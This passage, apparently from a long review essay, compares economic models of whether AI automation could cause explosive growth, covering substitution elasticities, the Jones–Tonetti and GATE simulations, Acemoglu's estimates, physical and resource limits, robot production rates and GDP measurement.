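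On the production side, Nordhaus simulated an economy in which the workforce is constant, machines improve by 10% a year and the elasticity of substitution between labour and information capital is 1.25. Capital's share of income slowly rises and growth accelerates, even though machines keep improving at the same rate. Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* counts six predictions that Nordhaus drew from the model in an early draft, four of which the data contradicted.

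Nordhaus published the final version in 2021 and again concluded that the singularity is not near. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists tests that include whether productivity growth was speeding up (it was slowing) and whether the capital share was heading for 100%. According to a comment on that summary, five of the seven tests failed and the other two pointed to a singularity more than 100 years away.

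The result for the capital share holds in more recent figures. In Jones and Tonetti's data, the share rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023. At that pace, it would take about another 150 years to reach 100%.

These tests would detect a singularity that approached gradually, as in Nordhaus's simulation, but they might give no warning of one that followed the removal of the last weak links. With a low σ, most of the gains from automation come late, as Erdil and Besiroglu also find, so we should expect slow growth in the early stages of automation whether or not an explosion follows.

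### Remote work during the pandemic

All the estimates so far come from small or gradual changes. AI could multiply the supply of cognitive work by a hundred or a thousand, and σ might be quite different for a change that large.

In Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work* (2025), Matthew Barnett looked at a bigger disturbance, the move of about a third of American workers to working from home in 2020. GDP fell by 9.2% between the last quarter of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, less than many economists had expected, and much of the fall could have come from people who stopped working altogether. Barnett reasoned that GDP should have fallen much further if remote and in-person work were strong complements. A CES formula fitted to US data since 2008 gave a σ of 12.9, which he advises taking with a "huge grain of salt".

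Barnett also considered the elasticity between skilled and unskilled workers. A meta-analysis of 682 estimates found that most were between 1 and 3, and suggested a true value closer to 4 after allowing for publication bias. As a pessimistic alternative, Barnett used 0.5, a common assumption for food and other goods.

The choice of σ greatly affects predicted output. GPT-4o classified 34% of job tasks as possible to do remotely. If AI increased the supply of remote work a hundredfold, the formula predicts that output would rise by a factor of about 30 at σ = 10, and a thousandfold increase would raise it by a factor of about 300. At σ = 0.5, output would only double, even if half of the displaced workers moved to in-person tasks. Barnett thinks an increase in output of more than tenfold is more likely.

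The pandemic is weak evidence for such a high σ. Most people who worked from home kept doing the same tasks in a different place, rather than substituting one task for another. The work that moved was also the easiest to move, so we can infer little about other work from its success. The government was also supporting incomes on a huge scale.

Barnett recognises another explanation, that many tasks people did in offices could always have been done remotely, but argues that automating them would have a very large effect either way. That doesn't follow if σ is low. Even if 60% of spending went on remote tasks, an infinite supply of them would raise output by only 48% at σ = 0.3, before any displaced workers moved to other tasks.

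The elasticity between skilled and unskilled workers is higher than σ, as is the one between capital and labour. When graduates become cheaper to hire, firms give them tasks that other workers used to do. The true value of σ could also be below 0.5. The economist Enghin Atalay studied what American industries buy from one another and found elasticities close to zero.

### Small changes and very large ones

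An estimate of how complementary tasks are can be badly wrong for large changes even if it is correct for small ones. Suppose an economy produces two services that customers regard as interchangeable. Each unit of the first takes 45 minutes of remote work and 15 minutes of in-person work, and each unit of the second takes 15 minutes of remote work and 45 minutes of in-person work. These requirements are fixed. With 50 hours of each kind of work, the economy produces 50 units of each service, or 100 in total.

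| Remote work (hours) | In-person work (hours) | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 100 | 50 | 150 |
| 150 | 50 | 200 |
| 50,000 | 50 | 200 |

At first, every extra hour of remote work adds a unit of output, because customers switch to the service that uses more of it. An economist with data from only the first three rows would conclude that remote and in-person work were perfect substitutes. But once all customers have switched, in-person work limits output, and the elasticity of substitution drops from infinity to zero. Real economies have many more products and stages of production, so the change would be less abrupt, but a high elasticity today does not rule out weak links later.

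The error can also go the other way, because firms can reorganize production around whatever becomes cheap. Suppose a firm can make a product in two ways. The usual method takes one hour of labour and one unit of compute, and the other takes six minutes of labour and 100 units of compute. If labour costs $50 an hour and compute costs $1 a unit, the usual method costs $51 and the other costs $105. If the price of compute falls by 10%, the firm still uses the usual method, so it appears to need labour and compute in fixed proportions. But if the price falls to 10 cents, the second method costs $15 against about $50 for the first, and the same workers can make ten times as much.

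Gwern's *‘tech economics’ directory* attributes the slow effects of automation partly to this kind of reorganization, because existing companies are built around people and would have to redesign themselves to benefit fully. Electricity is the usual precedent. According to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*, the first commercial power station opened in 1882, but electricity did not overtake steam power in the US economy until 1920, and its largest effects on productivity took about 40 years to appear. An estimate based on a few years of data would have missed most of that adjustment.

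Jones and Tonetti's accounting covers seventy years, so it includes a good deal of past reorganization. In their model, though, a new method that needs fewer people counts as automation and raises x without changing σ. If companies redesign themselves around AI faster than they did around earlier machines, a forecast based on the historical automation rate will be too low, even if σ really is 0.3.

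## How fast would growth rise in calibrated models?

Even if economists agreed that σ was 0.3, they would still need to know how fast automation will proceed to forecast growth. Forecasts from fairly similar equations range from less than a tenth of a percentage point of extra growth a year to world growth of 23% in 2027. Most of that gap comes from different assumptions about the pace of automation.

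### Jones and Tonetti's simulations

Jones and Tonetti follow their accounting of the past with a simulation of the future, in which the pace of automation is a result rather than an assumption. Firms make goods from tasks as before, with σ at 0.3. The economy spends a fixed share of its output on research, so automating a task in production also automates it in research. Research adds to a stock of ideas, Q, which makes people slightly better at their tasks and machines much better:

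human productivity = Q^θ_L

machine productivity in task i = Q^θ_K × f(i)

Here f(i) is smaller for tasks that are harder for machines. As Q grows, firms automate one task after another, and the extra output pays for more research.

The section on partial automation measured this feedback by F, the percentage by which output per person eventually rises for each 1% rise in total output. Jones and Tonetti call it Φ, and in their model

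Φ = (1/d) × [θ_L + θ_K × s/(1−s)]

where s is the long-run capital share, about 36%, and d is 3. Suppose output rises by 1%. Research spending rises by 1% too, which eventually adds a third of 1% to the stock of ideas. Each extra 1% of ideas makes people 0.5% more productive. It makes machines 4.13% more productive if they keep improving as they have in US private business since 1950. The machines' gain counts for 0.57 of its size, which is s/(1−s). The s is there because machines earn only that share of income, and 1/(1−s) is Zeira's multiplier. So

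Φ = (0.5 + 4.13 × 0.57)/3 = 0.95

If machines throughout the economy improved as fast as they have in the computer industry, θ_K would be 9.96:

Φ = (0.5 + 9.96 × 0.57)/3 = 2.06

As before, growth explodes if this number is above one. At 0.95, growth eventually settles at 19% a year if the population grows by 1% a year. But the economy takes a very long time to get there. Each round of feedback is only 5% smaller than the one before, so it takes about 14 rounds to produce half of the total effect, and each round requires new research.

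The value of 0.95 is too close to one for much confidence about which side of the line the economy is on. Φ passes one if the long-run capital share is above 37.7%, and in Jones and Tonetti's own data the share was 42% in 2023. (They calculate the long-run share as 1/[μ(1−σ)], where μ describes how quickly machines get worse as tasks get harder. The draft gives μ as 3.46, which implies 41%. The 36% follows from 3.93, the value printed next to it for another parameter, so the two have probably been swapped.)

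Whether Φ is just below or just above one makes little difference this century, though. A capital share of 42% would give a Φ of 1.16. By the singularity formula from the first section, with Φ−1 in place of φ, an economy growing at 2% would then reach infinite income in about 300 years. Population growth would bring the date forward, but the first decades would look much the same.

### The slow path and the fast path

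If automation follows its historical pattern, growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only about 2.5% by 2075. Income in 2060 is 13% higher than it would have been at a constant 2% growth rate, equivalent to an extra 0.3 percentage points of growth a year over forty years.

Even this modest rise may not all come from feedback between ideas and automation. To match the past, Jones and Tonetti assume that other sources of productivity initially shrink by 0.6% a year, and that this decline slowly fades to zero. Ending a decline of that size would by itself raise growth from 2% to 2.6%. Although the change is gradual, it means the slow path doesn't fully isolate the effect of automation.

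On the computer pattern, growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and is close to 10% by 2040. Income in 2040 is 2.4 times the old trend, and by 2050 it is more than seven times. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. The simulation starts in 2020, but American growth did not jump to 4.2% that year, so it is better to read these dates as years since machines began improving at the faster rate.

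The singularity formula puts the explosion about 23 years after the start, or 1/(1.06 × 0.042). In the full model it takes about 40 years, because the tasks humans still do limit output until firms have automated nearly all of them.

These numbers are still changing. In Jones and Tonetti's February draft, machines improved at least five percentage points a year faster than people in every sector, but in the March version the minimum was three. In the slides for a talk Jones gave in May, growth on the fast path reaches 13% by 2040 instead of 9.6%, while the slow path is almost the same as in March.

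### Why very different futures look alike

Jones and Tonetti simulate each pattern for their three long-run cases. On the historical pattern, growth ends up near 0.5% if machines never do the last 3% of tasks, explodes if they eventually do everything, and becomes fast but finite if the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero without reaching it. Yet the three paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years.

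This is because the three economies differ only in tasks that firms won't reach for a long time. Jones and Tonetti estimate that people still did 19% of tasks in 2023. If firms automate 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year, the human share takes 109 years to fall to 3%, and until then firms in all three economies automate much the same tasks. A rising automation rate shortens the wait. At 4% a year, the initial rate on the computer pattern, the fall to 3% takes 46 years.

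Economists therefore couldn't use growth figures from the 2040s to work out whether the last few tasks will ever be automated, though they could easily distinguish the slow path, with growth of 2.2% a year, from the fast one, with 10%.

### Epoch AI's GATE model

*GATE*, short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, starts from computing power instead of the history of automation. Each year, an imaginary planner divides the world's output among consumption, ordinary capital, AI chips, and research on better chips and software, to make a typical household as well off as possible over time. The model defines "effective compute" as the number of chips multiplied by their speed and by the efficiency of the software.

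Some of this compute trains AI systems, and the amount of training determines which tasks they can do. More training automates nothing new until it passes a threshold. After that, each tenfold increase automates the same additional share of tasks, until AI can do them all. For example, if AI can already do 10% of tasks and the remaining 90% lie within five tenfold increases, each increase adds 18%. Letting a system work longer on a problem can partly make up for less training. With one plausible set of values, using up to 100 times more compute per task expands the range of tasks as much as ten times more training.

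The rest of the compute runs the trained systems. The number of "digital workers" on a task is the compute assigned to it divided by the compute needed to match one person. The model combines digital and human workers in a CES formula with σ at about 0.61, then combines the resulting labour with capital and natural resources to produce output. Some of that output is spent on more chips. Costs rise steeply when the chip supply expands quickly, and heat limits how much computing the world can do.

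In the default run, Potlogea and Ho report, growth can exceed 20% a year when AI is able to do only 30% of tasks. Reaching 30% growth takes 50–70%. The run has the world economy growing by 23% in 2027, which they themselves consider extremely unlikely. They also tried three changes that slow growth down:

- Research is much less productive for those who pay for it, because others share the benefits.
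- Investors think there is a 50% chance that automation will stop at 30% of tasks.
- Workers who lose a task to AI never move to another.

With all three in place, growth is still 12% when AI can do 40% of tasks, and it becomes explosive at around full automation.

The most obvious problem is that the planner invests far more than the world actually did. It spends $25 trillion on AI in 2025, about 24% of world output, because AI could take over work for which people now earn about $50 trillion a year. When Epoch AI announced *GATE*, it described compute spending of 10% of world output as a roughly fifty-fold increase, which implies that actual spending was about 0.2%. The dates in the default run were therefore out of date almost immediately. With the changes for research and investor doubt, the planner still spends about 15% of world output in the first year. Potlogea and Ho take the gap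 as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but acknowledge that the model may be missing something investors can see.

Economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin discussed the model in Empiricrafting's *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* and put the chance of such growth in 2027 at around one in a thousand. Their main objection is that the curve linking compute to automation has little justification. By default, the model assumes AI can do every task, including physical work, at 10^36 operations, which is 100 billion times the training compute of GPT-4. Even with the most pessimistic settings the website allowed, Benzell got 10% world growth in 2030. The model assumes that enough compute will eventually automate any task, which weakens Potlogea and Ho's claim that their result is robust.

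Benzell also complained that the model uses one σ for every pair of tasks, including trimming a hedge and driving a bus. The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed the model for Epoch AI, was more concerned that σ never changes, since AI that now does routine work for experienced staff might later supervise or replace them. He also asked for more discussion of what the model misses by leaving out new tasks, and more analysis of how private investment would differ from the planner's.

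Other critics think GATE is too cautious. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued in another review that its assumptions effectively ignore superhuman performance, such as AI systems that do better research than any person or find ways to build chip factories much faster. The model's 95th-percentile scenario was much slower than his median expectation. GATE also leaves out technical progress outside AI, which would add to growth. But it may overstate growth by letting software do physical work without robots, and *On Not Feeling the AGI* objects that it ignores regulatory, legal and social obstacles.

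Epoch AI states that GATE's results are conditional on the model's assumptions and are not Epoch AI's own forecasts. It seems right to treat them that way, because GATE is much more informative about what rapid automation would do to output than about whether automation will be rapid.

### Two estimates from 2024

The economist Daron Acemoglu reached a far lower figure in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), using a formula that needs no value for σ as long as the changes are small:

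gain in TFP = share of the economy's tasks affected × average cost saving in those tasks

Acemoglu took about 20% of tasks to be exposed to AI and assumed that companies would find it worth using in 23% of those within ten years, which makes 4.6% of all tasks. Experiments with early AI tools suggested labour savings of about 27%. Since labour was a little over half of the cost of these tasks, the total saving was about 14.4%. The gain in TFP is then

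0.046 × 0.144 = 0.66% over ten years

or less than 0.1 percentage points a year. Acemoglu reduced it a little further because the experiments covered tasks that are unusually easy for AI to learn.

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel replied in *AI and Growth* (2024), questioning some of Acemoglu's empirical choices and, as Jones and Tonetti report, arriving at about 0.7 points a year. That is 7% over a decade, so the inputs have to multiply to about ten times Acemoglu's estimate. To illustrate, AI would add 6.9% if it affected 60% of tasks, was worth using in half of those and cut their cost by 23%. Acemoglu's list of exposed tasks can't produce a gain that large, because even if companies used AI in all of them, the saving of 14.4% would add only 2.9% over ten years.

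Both estimates were reasonable summaries of the evidence in 2024, but that evidence came from AI systems that are now obsolete. By May 2026, Jones could cite Claude Opus 4.5, which performed better than any human on a two-hour coding exam set by its developer, Anthropic. In METR's tests, the length of software tasks that AI could complete had also been doubling every few months. The share of tasks that AI affects is therefore probably much larger than 4.6% by now, and the savings may be larger too. Both forecasts cover the ten years to 2034, so neither has yet proved right or wrong. The formula also leaves out new products and faster research, which produce most of the growth in the explosive models.

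### What accounts for the gap?

| Model | σ | Automation assumed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Not needed | AI worth using in 4.6% of tasks within ten years | Under 0.1 points of extra TFP growth a year |
| Aghion and Bunel | Not needed | Same formula with larger inputs | About 0.7 points of extra TFP growth a year |
| Jones and Tonetti, historical pattern | 0.3 | 1.7% of remaining tasks a year, then faster | 2.5% growth by 2075 |
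| Jones and Tonetti, computer pattern | 0.3 | 4% of remaining tasks a year, then faster | Nearly 10% growth by 2040; infinite income by about 2060 unless some tasks always need people |
| *GATE*, default | 0.61 | Every task once effective compute is high enough | 23% growth in 2027 |
| *GATE*, with all three changes | 0.61 | Same, but with less investment and no job changes | 12% growth when AI can do 40% of tasks |
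| Korinek and Suh, baseline AGI | 0.5 | Every task within 20 years | Growth settles at 18% |
| Davidson and colleagues | 1 | All software research and 5% of other work at once | Singularity within six years |

A rough calculation shows how much of the difference between GATE and Jones and Tonetti's slow path comes from σ. When machines are plentiful and displaced workers move to other tasks, automation raises the effective amount of labour by x/(1−σ) a year, where x is the automation rate. According to Benzell, GATE starts with 10% of tasks automated. That share has to reach about 30% in roughly two years to match GATE's growth figures, so x is about 12.6%. With σ at 0.61, effective labour then grows by 32% a year. If labour has a weight of two-thirds in production, this adds 21 percentage points to growth, close to the 23% in the default run.

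If σ were 0.3 and automation just as fast, the contribution would be 12 points. If σ stayed at 0.61 but firms automated only 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year, it would be less than 3 points. So the pace of automation matters much more than σ in this comparison. The two models count tasks differently, since Jones and Tonetti include everything machines already did in 1950, but that is unlikely to explain a sevenfold difference in x.

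The same arithmetic explains most of the effect when GATE's workers can't change tasks. The multiplier drops from 1/(1−σ) to σ/(1−σ), which cuts automation's contribution from 21 points to 13 even if tasks are automated just as fast.

### Objections to the slow path

Coey accepts Jones and Tonetti's work as an account of past automation but doubts that it will persuade people who expect rapid growth from AI. Nothing in the model is specific to AI, and its parameters describe an economy that mostly didn't have it. If AI helps scientists find and combine earlier results, ideas may become easier to find. Lowering d from 3 to 2 to reflect this would raise Φ on the historical pattern from 0.95 to 1.43. But by the simple formula, an economy growing at 2% would still be more than a century from a singularity, so making ideas easier to find would not be enough on its own to make growth rise quickly.

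Two of Coey's other suggestions could make a bigger difference in the near term. The model has a single stock of ideas, so it can't represent AI research that speeds up AI research in particular. It also has no digital workers, whose number would grow with investment in AI. In a task model, a digital worker is a machine that can do many of the remaining human tasks. If large numbers of them arrived, x would jump, and the main dispute is over how fast x can rise.

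Bayesian Investor disputes it, expecting growth of at least 30% by 2040. The post argues that AI crossed a threshold about a decade ago, when developers moved from systems built for a single task to systems that carry over what they learn from one task to another. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect. The post cites METR's measurements as evidence that AI is catching up with people at cognitive work, and predicts that robots will match a typical worker at general physical labour around 2030. It takes the slow path to imply that this won't happen until the 2040s or later.

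Bayesian Investor attributes the slow growth almost entirely to Jones and Tonetti's low σ, but the calculation above suggests that the automation rate matters more. With σ at 0.3, growth of 30% a year from automation alone would require firms to automate about 21% of the remaining tasks each year, twelve times the historical rate. The share of tasks done by humans would halve every 3.3 years, and the supply of machines would have to keep up.

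Jones and Tonetti's figures give some support to each side. The automation rate has risen substantially in software, where AI should appear first, but it has slowed slightly since 2000 in private business as a whole. METR has mostly measured software work, so its results are of little use for predicting how soon robots will do physical jobs such as rewiring an old building. If general-purpose robots did arrive in 2030 at a low price, the historical automation rate would be the wrong guide, and even the pattern seen with computers might be too slow.

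In the essay *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones calls it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will make growth accelerate, but he expects weak links to delay the large gains. In the May talk, he pointed out that electricity and computers each took about 50 years to change the economy, and that growth stayed at 2% throughout. Perhaps those inventions only kept growth from slowing down, and AI will do the same for a while.

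His most concrete example is the driverless car, which is still spreading more than twenty years after DARPA, the American defence research agency, held its 2005 race for autonomous vehicles. This shows how long the last part of a task can take to automate. But it is a weak reply to Bayesian Investor, because the dispute is about whether systems that learn many tasks at once will be quicker, and most of those years were spent on systems built only for driving.

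Jones also thinks AI would still be important even with a delay of decades. He expects it to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. Weak links delay the benefits of AI but could bring its dangers sooner, because someone who uses AI to break one essential link, such as the financial system, can do great damage without automating anything else.

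## What could hold growth back once machines can do human work?

The dispute over the slow path is mostly about when machines will be able to do the remaining human tasks. Even when they can, the economy will still need land, energy, metals, time to build things, legal permission and customers. A shortage of any one of these could cap output, lower the growth rate or only delay the acceleration.

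### Land and other fixed resources

Trammell and Korinek add a resource in fixed supply, W, which they call land for short:

Y = A × F(K, L)^ᾱ × W^(1−ᾱ)

F combines capital and labour, ᾱ is their joint share of income, and the rest goes to the owners of land. Once machines can replace workers, investment can expand everything inside F, so on a steady path

growth = g + ᾱ × growth

growth = g/(1−ᾱ)

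where g is TFP growth. This is Zeira's multiplier with a larger exponent. When only capital accumulates and it earns a third of income, growth is 1.5 times g. Natural resources now earn less than 5% of income. If their share were exactly 5%, growth after full automation would be 20 times g. With g at 1% a year, that is a rise from 1.5% to 20%.

In this model, land lowers the growth rate without capping output. It keeps growth from accelerating forever as machines improve, so growth instead settles, very slowly, at a constant rate. If people save 20% of output, 5% of machines wear out each year, and machines at first produce twice their own value annually, growth starts at 34% a year and is still 26% after fifty years. By then output would have risen more than two-millionfold, so other limits would clearly take effect sooner.

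Samuel Hammond, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), objects that such models depend on a knife-edge condition. If the exponent on accumulable inputs is even slightly below one, diminishing returns eventually end the growth. That is true when technology stands still, but the end can be a long way off. With an exponent of 0.95, no technical progress and machines that at first produce output equal to their own value each year, the capital stock grows about a trillionfold before it stops growing.

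If machines also do the research, a 5% resource share doesn't even prevent a singularity. The sum from the section on past acceleration becomes 0.95 + 0.32 = 1.27, and the resource share would have to exceed 32% to bring the sum below one.

The result changes if resources are complements to everything else. Suppose the elasticity of substitution between the two is ½ and resources start with 5% of income. Unlimited machines would then raise output at most 20-fold, or 3.6-fold if the elasticity were 0.3. In the first case, resource owners would receive half of income by the time output had risen tenfold. After that, output could grow only as fast as people learned to get more out of each unit of land or energy. Trammell and Korinek show that if ideas for doing so get harder to find as quickly as ideas in general, growth eventually slows even when production and research are both fully automated.

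They don't expect such a hard limit soon, because the resource share is not rising appreciably. But they point out that the elasticity of substitution between energy and other inputs is often well below one over short periods and higher over long ones. Resources may have stayed cheap only because people kept inventing ways to use less of them, so a sudden boom could run into shortages that a gradual one would avoid.

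### Energy and the laws of physics

Sunlight delivers energy to the Earth's surface more than 5,000 times as fast as people use it, according to Trammell and Korinek. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that solar power on Earth could raise energy capture about 3,000-fold. Land leaves less room for growth. Erdil and Besiroglu note that towns and other built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, so the built-up area could grow 67-fold.

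Land and sunlight are true limits on output, unless people learn to use less of them for each unit they produce. If land and energy use had to rise in step with output, growth of 30% a year would use up the land in 16 years and the sunlight in 32. An economy could therefore grow explosively for over a decade before it ran out of either.

Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, conclude that if AI raises the growth of electricity demand from 3% to 15% a year, humanity would exhaust every energy source on Earth in decades instead of millennia. This seems overstated, because they also say the time is inversely proportional to the growth rate, which would make it only five times shorter. If energy use started at a five-thousandth of Earth's sunlight, it would equal all of it in about 290 years at 3% growth and 60 years at 15%. Data centres are already close to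 the faster rate. The International Energy Agency, cited in *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026), projects that their electricity use will rise from about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 950 in 2030, or 14% a year.

Physical law also limits efficiency. By Carnot's theorem, an engine that runs on heat can turn at most

1 − (temperature of its surroundings / temperature of its heat source)

of that heat into work, with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. For steam at 600°C and cooling water at 25°C, the limit is 66%. If a power station already manages 45%, no discovery, however brilliant, can improve it by more than about half.

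Aghion and colleagues argue that such limits could rule out a singularity, but machines could still build more power stations. If power is the only scarce input and each station's output is fixed, total output is proportional to the number of stations, as in the AK model. Carnot's limit would then keep growth from accelerating indefinitely, but its steady rate could be very high.

Experiments that have to run one after another could have a similar effect by limiting how fast technology can improve. In the fixed-factor model, a limit of 2% a year would still allow output to grow by 40%.

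### How fast can machines multiply?

In the AK model, the economy grows fastest when people reinvest everything. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate this maximum rate for an economy with many industries.

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) applies the method to 2017 US government tables of what 402 industries buy from one another. Binder assumes that robots and computers replace all workers but production methods stay the same. Output then doubles in roughly 15 months at today's operating hours, or 10 to 11 months if equipment runs around the clock. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, from the longer series behind the essay, estimates that the 15 months would become just over two years if robots and computing cost ten times as much as expected. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* puts the doubling time at four to eight months if production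 methods are redesigned for robots.

These are maximum rates, which assume that all output is reinvested. Binder calculates that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months. People today consume about four-fifths of output. If growth falls in proportion to reinvestment, reinvesting the remaining fifth would give growth of about 18% a year, well short of 30%. Binder expects more saving than today because countries and companies would be competing to expand.

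Worse ores would make little difference at first. Copper and nickel mines might need two to three times as much capital per tonne over the economy's first several doublings, but mining is only about 1% of output. Oil is a bigger problem, since building an economy four times as large would use up most of the reserves. Switching to solar or nuclear power at today's costs would lengthen the doubling time to nearly two years. The effect of rarer metals is less certain. One reader of *Part 1* calculated that getting today's supply of gold and silver from ordinary rock would cost more than the entire economy produces.

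The economy also has to reach this fast path first. It now makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools, and power supply is the slowest essential industry to expand. The table shows how long *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* gives it to grow after full automation:

| Assumptions | Power supply doubles | Power supply quadruples |
|---|---|---|
| Today's operating hours, no construction delays | 4.3 years | 6.2 years |
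| Round-the-clock operation, no construction delays | 2.4 years | 3.8 years |
| Round the clock, half-year delays, 50% saving | 4.3 years | 6.6 years |
| Round the clock, one-year delays, 30% saving | 6.7 years | Over 10 years |

In the third row, power supply grows by about 17% a year during the first doubling and 35% during the second. Construction time therefore mainly delays the acceleration, although long delays combined with low saving also make it slower. The model assumes that a planner directs investment perfectly, as in *GATE*, and that mature robots exist from the start. Several readers also doubted that advanced chip production could double so quickly. The reply was that chips are a small part of the capital needed, but that a shortage within a larger industry might not show up in the tables.

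In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) look instead at factories and components. Manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, mostly for research and marketing. Output was doubling every six months, though from a tiny base. Production of industrial arms, a mature business, was doubling every eight years. New factories take 6–9 months to build in China at best, and two years or more in most Western countries. The scarcest components are precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. The present supply would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year if none went to other uses.

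Suppose robots suddenly became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027. Denain and Rivière think production of 1.5–3 million humanoids a year would clearly be achievable by the end of 2030, and 5–10 million plausible. A robot working day and night works about as many hours as four full-time workers, so making ten million robots a year would add the equivalent of 40 million workers each year. Billions of people do physical work, so the number of robots would have to double several more times before they could do most of it. The forecast leaves out robots that build robots, which could speed up the later doublings.

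Physical output could also rise before robots are common. *The Industrial Explosion* estimates that AI could direct human workers well enough to double their productivity, triple the efficiency of their organisations and double the number of people in manual work, together raising output about tenfold. These are guesses, and a threefold gain from better management alone seems optimistic.

### Nine objections to explosive growth

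Erdil and Besiroglu ask whether each of nine objections would prevent growth of 30% a year once AI can replace human workers:

| Objection | Would it block explosive growth? | Their main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Unlikely | The rewards for lifting or evading the rules would be enormous |
| Scarce land, energy or capital | Unlikely | Land and energy use could grow about a hundredfold |
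| Slow automation | Unlikely | Even a slow transition should take only 30–40 years, with most gains near the end |
| AI that people can't trust to act as intended | Unlikely | It would have to keep people in a large share of tasks |
| Research harder than expected | Very unlikely | Cheap digital workers could be enough without new ideas |
| GDP statistics that miss the growth | Unlikely | Statisticians would notice and adapt |
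| Preference for human-made goods and services | Very unlikely | Output could still rise at least eightfold |
| No acceleration from earlier inventions | Very unlikely | None of them let investment produce workers |
| Fundamental physical limits | Very unlikely | The economy is still far from them |

Even if each obstacle is unlikely to block explosive growth, the chance that at least one does can be high. If "unlikely" meant 15% and "very unlikely" 5%, and the nine obstacles were independent, the chance that none of them blocked explosive growth would be only 36%. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that they aren't independent, because if AI is good at getting around one bottleneck, it is probably good at getting around others. They consider it unreasonable to put the chance of explosive growth below 20%.

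They also use history to make a rough estimate of how likely scarce inputs are to hold growth back. Growth has sped up about thirtyfold since the agricultural era and met one great bottleneck, when population stopped rising with output. That record suggests a 40% chance of meeting another before growth speeds up another tenfold. They lower the figure because there is still so much room to use more land and energy, but one past bottleneck is very little evidence either way.

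They expect regulation to work like nuclear arms control, which slowed the spread of weapons without stopping it. They cite England, which banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers from the 1780s to the 1840s, but smugglers defeated the ban. This shows that one country can't easily keep a technology from others. It is weaker evidence about rules that countries apply at home, such as a requirement for human judges or a years-long planning process for a power station. Binder replies that production would move to whichever place allowed it, and other places would always be tempted to follow. Regulation would then only delay growth, unless nearly every country kept the same rules for decades.

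Hammond doubts that existing institutions could survive such rapid growth. Erdil and Besiroglu cite China's sustained growth of about 10% a year as a precedent, but China was catching up from a low base with technology that already existed. Hammond likens the difference between catching up and growing that fast from an advanced level to the difference between a car that reaches 60 miles an hour in four seconds and one that goes from 60 to 600 in the same time. Hammond expects AI to speed up growth, perhaps dramatically, but only until the economy has absorbed each new technology.

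Slow adoption could keep growth below the threshold even if the total gain were huge. A 10,000-fold rise in output spread evenly over eighty years is only 12% growth a year. Lags of a few years would matter much less, since nobody can predict to within a decade or two when the technology will arrive.

### Services that people want from people

Customers may want a human to do some jobs even if a machine could do them better, and these jobs could become weak links that hold back growth. Trammell and Korinek repeat Korinek's list of candidates: childcare, sport and the arts, religious services, and oversight of AI. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that if such jobs made up 25% of all tasks and the elasticity of substitution between tasks were a third, output could still rise eightfold once the other workers had moved into them. With 10% of tasks, the gain is 32-fold. But the eightfold gain would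 have to arrive within eight years to keep growth at 30% a year, so if automation is slow, this objection is stronger than "very unlikely" suggests.

The share of such tasks may also rise as people get richer. Hammond points out that machines can already pour coffee, yet baristas in Washington earn over $17 an hour. Their customers are rich enough to pay for a person. People could likewise spend a growing share of their income on human services, which would cap GDP even while factories kept multiplying.

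Growth might also slow because people have all the goods they want. Hammond notes that a rich man with a garage full of cars still has only 24 hours a day to drive them. But Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. Output growing at 30% a year would take almost nine years to increase tenfold, so satiation would probably come too late to prevent explosive growth, though it could end it. Even if consumers had enough, governments could keep building for other reasons, including an arms race.

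### Would GDP show it?

Real GDP growth weights each good's growth by its share of spending, so if a good becomes very cheap, its share can fall faster than its quantity grows.

In a simple example, an economy has one good made by machines and one service that only people provide. The elasticity of substitution between them is ½, and each starts with half of spending. Output of the machine-made good then doubles every year, while output of the service stays the same.

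| Year | Quantity of machine-made good | Its share of spending | Real GDP | GDP growth over the next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 1 | 33% |
| 1 | 2 | 33% | 1.33 | 20% |
| 2 | 4 | 20% | 1.60 | 11% |
| 5 | 32 | 3% | 1.94 | 1.5% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.1% | 2.00 | 0.05% |

Factory output rises a thousandfold in ten years, but real GDP only doubles. Even so, growth passes 30% in the first year. At year-0 prices, the same output would be worth about 512 times as much as at the start. If the goods were substitutes with an elasticity of 2, real GDP would rise 272-fold.

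The doubling is correct if GDP is supposed to measure what consumers gain. Erdil and Besiroglu show that with this kind of demand, GDP rises exactly in step with consumers' satisfaction, and people in the example badly want more of the service. But GDP would be a poor guide to how many drones or power stations the economy could build, which is why Binder measures physical output.

Statisticians can also make real mistakes. They often add new products late, so if a robot's price falls from $100,000 to $20,000 before it enters the price index, they never count that fall as growth. They also leave out most free services. By one estimate that Erdil and Besiroglu cite, counting free online content would have added only 0.03 percentage points a year to American growth between 1995 and 2014. The error could be much larger in an economy where most of what AI produced was free.

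## Do current data show an acceleration?

GDP may be a poor gauge of an explosion, but it isn't the only number to watch. The models in earlier sections differ in what should change first:

| If this is happening | Early sign | Output growth in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| Automation continues at its historical pace | Almost none | About 2% a year, reaching 2.5% by 2075 |
| All machines start improving as fast as computers have | Productivity growth | Over 4% at once, over 6% within ten years |
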